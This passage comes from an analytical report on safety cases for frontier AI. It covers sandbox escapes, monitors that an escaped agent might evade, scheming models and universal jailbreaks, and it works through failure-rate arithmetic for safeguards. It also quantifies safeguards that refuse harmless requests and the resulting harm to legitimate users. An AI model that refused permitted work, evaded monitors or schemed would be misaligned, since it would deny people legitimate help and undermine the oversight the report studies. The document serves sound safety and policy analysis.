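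These incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many sandboxes worked as intended. But they make it hard to defend a safety case that treats a breach of isolation as a one-in-a-million event. The September failure is especially relevant because it happened after engineers had identified the problem and worked on it. However, OpenAI detected and contained that breach, so not every breach should be treated as a catastrophe.

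OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also advises against relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and describes monitoring and other protections that should still work if a sandbox fails. A safety case that follows this advice would treat isolation as one of several supports. Monitoring provides independent support only if an agent that escapes the sandbox cannot also avoid the monitor, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found shows that developers have to test whether it can.

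### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after the second isolation failure, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

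The guidelines call for evidence about how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the sandbox contains it and whether monitors would catch it misbehaving. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that would block a run, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

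The review process resembles a search for defeaters. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

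These rules address some of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, because they apply while a model is still in training and allow new evidence to overturn the case. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company that wants to finish the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought fully implementing the rules would greatly improve on current practice but was unsure it would be enough.

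In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models during training and internal use, complementing its own safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

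By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to the public. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared industry standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross a set level of capability. The proposal doesn't specify how the standards would be enforced or what role governments would play.

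## What level of confidence to require

A safety case has to show that a risk is below some limit. Somebody has to choose that limit and decide how much confidence to require that the system meets it. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power settled these questions over decades. Developers and regulators of language models can try to derive the answers from the stakes, but most of the inputs are guesses.

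### From a tolerable risk to a failure rate

One method starts from how often society would tolerate a catastrophe and works backwards. Suppose that attackers run *N* serious misuse campaigns a year, that each defeats the safeguards with probability *p*, and that a defeated safeguard leads to a catastrophe with probability *c*. The expected number of catastrophes a year is *N* × *p* × *c*. If the tolerable number is *T*, then

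*p* ≤ *T*/(*N* × *c*)

In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 campaigns a year, a defeated safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, and the tolerable rate is one catastrophe in 10,000 years. The permitted failure rate is then 0.0001/(1,000 × 0.001), or 1 in 10,000 campaigns.

To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a system meets this limit, a red team would need to run about 30,000 independent campaigns without a success. If each took seven hours, about as long as AISI's expert needed to break the stronger of two systems, 100 experts would need more than a year, and the developer could not update the system during that time. AISI's experts have broken every system they tested, so current systems could meet this limit only against much weaker attackers.

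With the invented numbers, there would be one catastrophe a year if every campaign got past the safeguards. A reader who finds that too pessimistic can lower *N* or *c*, which raises the permitted failure rate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Permitted failure rate | Clean campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 100 campaigns a year | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
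| 10,000 campaigns a year | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe | 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| One catastrophe tolerated in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| One catastrophe tolerated in a million years | 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 99 percent confidence instead of 95 | 1 in 10,000 | about 46,050 |

A tenfold change in any of the three inputs changes the amount of testing tenfold, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent increases it by only about half. In practice, the input that people know least about therefore matters most. This is probably the chance that a defeated safeguard leads to catastrophe, because there is no accident record to estimate it from. The tolerance is a choice, and developers can learn something about the number of campaigns from the accounts they ban. If the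 number of campaigns and the chance of catastrophe could each be ten times higher or lower than assumed, the permitted failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

The formula also assumes that every campaign must find its own way past the safeguards. At the permitted rate, there is about a 10 percent chance each year that at least one of the 1,000 campaigns finds a universal jailbreak. If that campaign publishes the jailbreak and 100 others use it before the developer blocks it, the expected number of successful campaigns rises about a hundredfold. The permitted failure rate for independent campaigns then falls to about 1 in a million. Blocking the jailbreak after 10 other campaigns have used it, instead of 100, would reduce the risk by about the same amount as cutting the failure rate ninefold.

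### How the cost of a mistake sets the confidence

The stakes determine which failure rate to test for, but the 95 percent confidence in the example is only a convention. Kaur replaces it with a rule that weighs two mistakes, releasing an unsafe system and needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let *L* be the cost of the wrong release divided by the cost of the needless delay. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1/*L*. A clean test multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the developer can release the system if

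likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × prior odds)

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds that the failure rate is unacceptable. The test then has to cut those odds a hundredfold. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one, this takes 915 prompts without a failure for an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

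The rule also shows when the conventional 95 percent confidence is enough. If the prior odds are even and an acceptable system never fails, a clean test that supports the limit with 95 percent confidence leaves odds of 1 to 20 that the system is unsafe. Release is then justified only if a wrong release does at most 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, and that ratio seems far too low when a wrong release could be catastrophic.

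A higher ratio requires little extra testing, because the number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of *L*. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, raising *L* from 100 to a million increases the requirement from about 92,000 clean prompts to about 276,000. But this assumes that the test is valid. In the earlier example of a model that might fail only in real use, the odds that it was unsafe never fell below 1 to 10, so if *L* were 100, no number of clean prompts would justify releasing it. When a mistake would be very harmful, developers therefore gain more from checking whether the test is valid than from adding prompts.

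The amount of testing required also depends on the prior. If the regulator in Kaur's example began with only a 10 percent probability that the system was unsafe, about 48,000 clean prompts would be enough for the lowest of the three failure rates. Someone who began more than about 99 percent sure that the system was acceptable could release it without any test. This is a good reason not to let developers choose the prior themselves. They should not choose *L* alone either, because a delay costs the developer money, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

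Skilled red teams can meet the same standard with far fewer trials. Kaur calculates that if a team breaks unsafe systems 90 percent of the time and acceptable ones 10 percent of the time, three clean campaigns are enough to cut the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of 100. However, the 10 percent rate for "acceptable" systems is 1,000 times the limit in the illustrative example, although most real attackers may be less skilled than the team.

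### Harmless requests that safeguards refuse

Kaur's rule accounts for the harm from delay but not the harm from safeguards that refuse harmless requests after release. Suppose that a filter receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At one setting, it misses 5 of the harmful requests and refuses 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. At a stricter setting, it misses 1 but refuses 1 percent, or about 10,000. The stricter setting stops 4 more harmful requests but refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,250 for each additional harmful request stopped. The stricter setting may be well worth using for requests about biological weapons, but not for requests to reproduce song lyrics.

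The same kind of rule applies to each request. If missing a harmful request is *K* times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the filter should block any request whose odds of being harmful are above 1/*K*. In this example, an average request has odds of about 1 in 10,000. With a *K* of 100,000, the filter would have to block even a request it had no information about, so there would be little point in offering the service.

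Mistaken refusals also mostly affect people whose work resembles an attacker's, such as biologists and security engineers, and some of that work protects the public. Exempting trusted users from the filters, as Anthropic does, reduces mistaken refusals, but the developer then depends on its vetting to keep attackers out of the exempt group. A complete requirement would therefore limit both the failure rate and the rate of mistaken refusals, separately for each kind of harm.

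### What the companies promise

The leading companies describe the standard for their safeguards in words. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July), a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that misuse will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also make a strong case that the safeguards are hard to get around reliably and for long. For models that could help create new weapons of this kind, the standard extends to well-funded groups.

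These are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on known weapons but makes no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting. Its own plan includes filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but this comparison does not specify how often either may fail. The main text of the policy contains no permitted failure rate for safeguards and no confidence level.

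Every three to six months, Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report that estimates the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

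OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), this version has stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, still found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

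*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted mainly from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10 percent for measurable safeguard thresholds (the study's example is a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent).

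Google DeepMind's framework tied its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It was more specific about security against theft, for which it used published security levels, but it set no acceptance criteria for misalignment.

Several companies do use numbers for other purposes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures define how large a harm must be to count, but not how unlikely the company must make it. OpenAI also has a numerical threshold for self-improvement, based on how much faster its models advance by a generation than they did in 2024. That threshold determines when stronger safeguards become necessary, not how well they must work.

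The overall scores are open to dispute. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework that came third, and one of them also co-wrote the proposal they used as their benchmark. They scored written commitments rather than what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The finding that the frameworks give no failure rates is more reliable, because anyone can check it in the documents. A company that added "below 1 percent" to its framework would also have to define the attackers, the requests, what counts as success and the confidence level. Even then, 1 percent is 100 times too high in the illustrative example.

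### What the law requires

According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no major regulatory framework, including the AI Act, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Act requires documentation of robustness and accuracy for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but does not specify what kind of evidence would suffice.

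California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may discourage precise promises, because a company that promises a failure rate below 1 percent risks a fine if tests show 2 percent, while a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A law that set a maximum failure rate, or required every framework to state one, would remove the advantage of vague promises.

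### A proposal for certification

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which also allows some accidents in return for mobility. A statistical test then determines whether the system meets the limit. The developer cannot choose the standard after seeing the result, and others can repeat the test.

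The proposed test, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the system on each, and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tail of the curve gives the probability of an error. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

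The test is poorly suited to the safeguards of language models. It covers accidental variation and excludes deliberate attacks. When a prompt contains random typing errors, a language model's scores often do not follow a bell curve, and in those cases the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That error is small for a score of about 94 percent, but it is 17 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

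The margin of error is a problem even for systems that suit the method better. The paper's example is a car's automatic braking system, which may fail at most once in a billion hours. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 quintillion images to reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. The example also compares an error probability per image with a limit per hour, although a camera takes many images in an hour. Levy and Perl describe it as a proof of concept and have not certified a real system.

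The first stage can be used without this particular test. An authority could set a permitted failure rate for misuse campaigns and accept red-teaming or a safety case as evidence. It would still have to choose the tolerance and estimate the chance of catastrophe, but it would have to do both in public.

### Numerical limits from other industries

Feakins and colleagues also think AI could borrow from industrial standards, and they compare the capability levels in companies' frameworks with safety integrity levels. But a safety integrity level comes with a range of tolerable failure rates, while a company's capability level requires stronger safeguards without stating how often they may fail. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, but nobody has set a limit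 for judging whether the remaining rate is acceptable.

Such limits are especially hard to set for human extinction. Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. No probability above zero would then be acceptable. They turn to a British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the responsible party stop when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no cost is excessive compared with an infinite harm, so anyone who applies the principle still has to give the catastrophe a finite weight, at least implicitly.

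The most serious objection to a numerical limit is that nobody may be able to tell whether a system meets it. Developers might then adjust uncertain inputs until the calculation gives the required answer, and the number would make a guess look like a measurement. Industrial experience partly supports this worry, since engineers still disagree about what it proves to follow the practices for a safety integrity level.

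A limit can still be useful if developers publish it next to what they have shown. Twenty clean campaigns support a failure rate of at most 14 percent. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, that rate is about 1,400 times too high, and the developer has to explain what other evidence fills the gap. Nobody could calculate that gap if the developer had only promised to make a strong argument.

### If companies cannot make the case in time

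Greenblatt, whose criticism of safety cases came up earlier, doubts that companies will meet a demanding limit for the most powerful systems. The limit is a 0.25 percent chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over its lifetime, which he considers roughly acceptable by common moral standards, though he has some sympathy for 1 percent. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work, he gives them less than a 20 percent chance of making a thorough case that they meet the 0.25 percent limit.

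Part of the difficulty is that companies would have to secure such a model against the most determined efforts of the most capable states. The other part is scheming. Greenblatt thinks that if all the evidence looked favourable, which he considers about 15 percent likely, he might lower his probability of scheming to about 3 percent. To reach 0.25 percent, a company would need further evidence that cut the odds about twelvefold, such as evidence that its monitoring would stop a scheming model. He sees perhaps a 40 percent chance that no such controls a competitive company could afford would achieve even a tenfold reduction.

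Greenblatt expects companies to continue without such a safety case, because the pause needed to make one could last many years and they would no longer be among the leading companies. He also thinks that a relatively responsible company should often continue, since it could use its models to reduce the risks from others. He therefore prefers risk analysis, which estimates the size of the risk, to a safety case, which is meant to show that the risk is small. He thinks work on a test is less valuable if a bad result would not change anyone's decision.

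Greenblatt's numbers are personal judgements, and he made the argument when Anthropic's October 2024 policy was its latest. Anthropic has since moved from a commitment to acceptable risk towards regular Risk Reports, which is close to what he expected. OpenAI stopped some of its work for two weeks and later for 11 days in 2026, which shows that a company will pause to deal with a specific problem. But these pauses were far shorter than the ones he has in mind.

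A forecast that companies will ignore a limit is not a reason for governments to drop it. Greenblatt sets aside a pause imposed on every developer because he thinks it unlikely, but a regulator deciding what to require has to consider it. Risk analysis also needs a limit at some point. An honest estimate of 3 percent is more informative than a failed attempt to prove 0.25 percent, but somebody still has to decide whether to continue at 3 percent. Greenblatt's argument mainly concerns models that might scheme, so it leaves open whether safeguards against human misuse of today's models can meet a limit.

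### Comparison with the risk that exists anyway

Another approach is to ask how much risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents little harm. Anthropic gives a related reason for its current policy. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

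Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring a developer's risk against the risk its competitors already create could let standards weaken across the industry. If ten developers each create a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per year, each can truthfully say that it raises the existing annual risk only from 9 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. Together they create an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times what any one of them would report. If one developer then relaxes its safeguards, the existing risk rises and the others can justify relaxing theirs.

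Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. If the company relies heavily on such a comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. For new biological and chemical weapons, the policy suggests judging what a model adds against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline prevents companies from using each release to justify the next.

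The comparison is most convincing when the alternative is real and at least as useful to an attacker. It gives little support to the developer of the most capable model, because nobody else offers the same help. It also depends on the other models' actual safeguards, which differ widely, as FAR.AI's tests showed. A developer that uses this argument should therefore test the alternatives as carefully as its own model.

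### Not deploying

The strictest position is that a developer should not release a system if no available evidence can show that it meets the limit. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies commit to pausing development or deployment if they cannot achieve the required safeguards. None of the 12 companies scored above 50 percent on this criterion. OpenAI promises not to deploy without sufficient safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell when the promise applies because "sufficient" has no measurable meaning. Kaur asks only that, when failures may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the developer admit that clean results cannot certify the system and name the other evidence it relies on.

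A general rule against release would take the models' benefits away from users, including those who use the models to defend against attacks. Lack of proof that a system is safe does not show that it is dangerous, and under the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 campaigns, no developer could release a general chatbot on the basis of direct testing alone. If only the most careful developers followed the rule, attackers could use other developers' models. The rule therefore works best when it binds every developer or when no other model offers the dangerous capability.

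Developers can also withhold only part of what a model could do. In the illustrative example, if offering the model only to vetted organisations reduced the number of serious campaigns from 1,000 a year to 10, the permitted failure rate would rise to 1 in 100, and 299 clean campaigns would support it with 95 percent confidence. If defences outside the model, such as checks on orders of dangerous materials, also made catastrophe ten times less likely after a failure, the permitted rate would rise to 1 in 10, and 29 clean campaigns would be enough. The developer would then need evidence that the vetting and the outside defences work that well, but a red team could realistically run enough campaigns to test the safeguards themselves.
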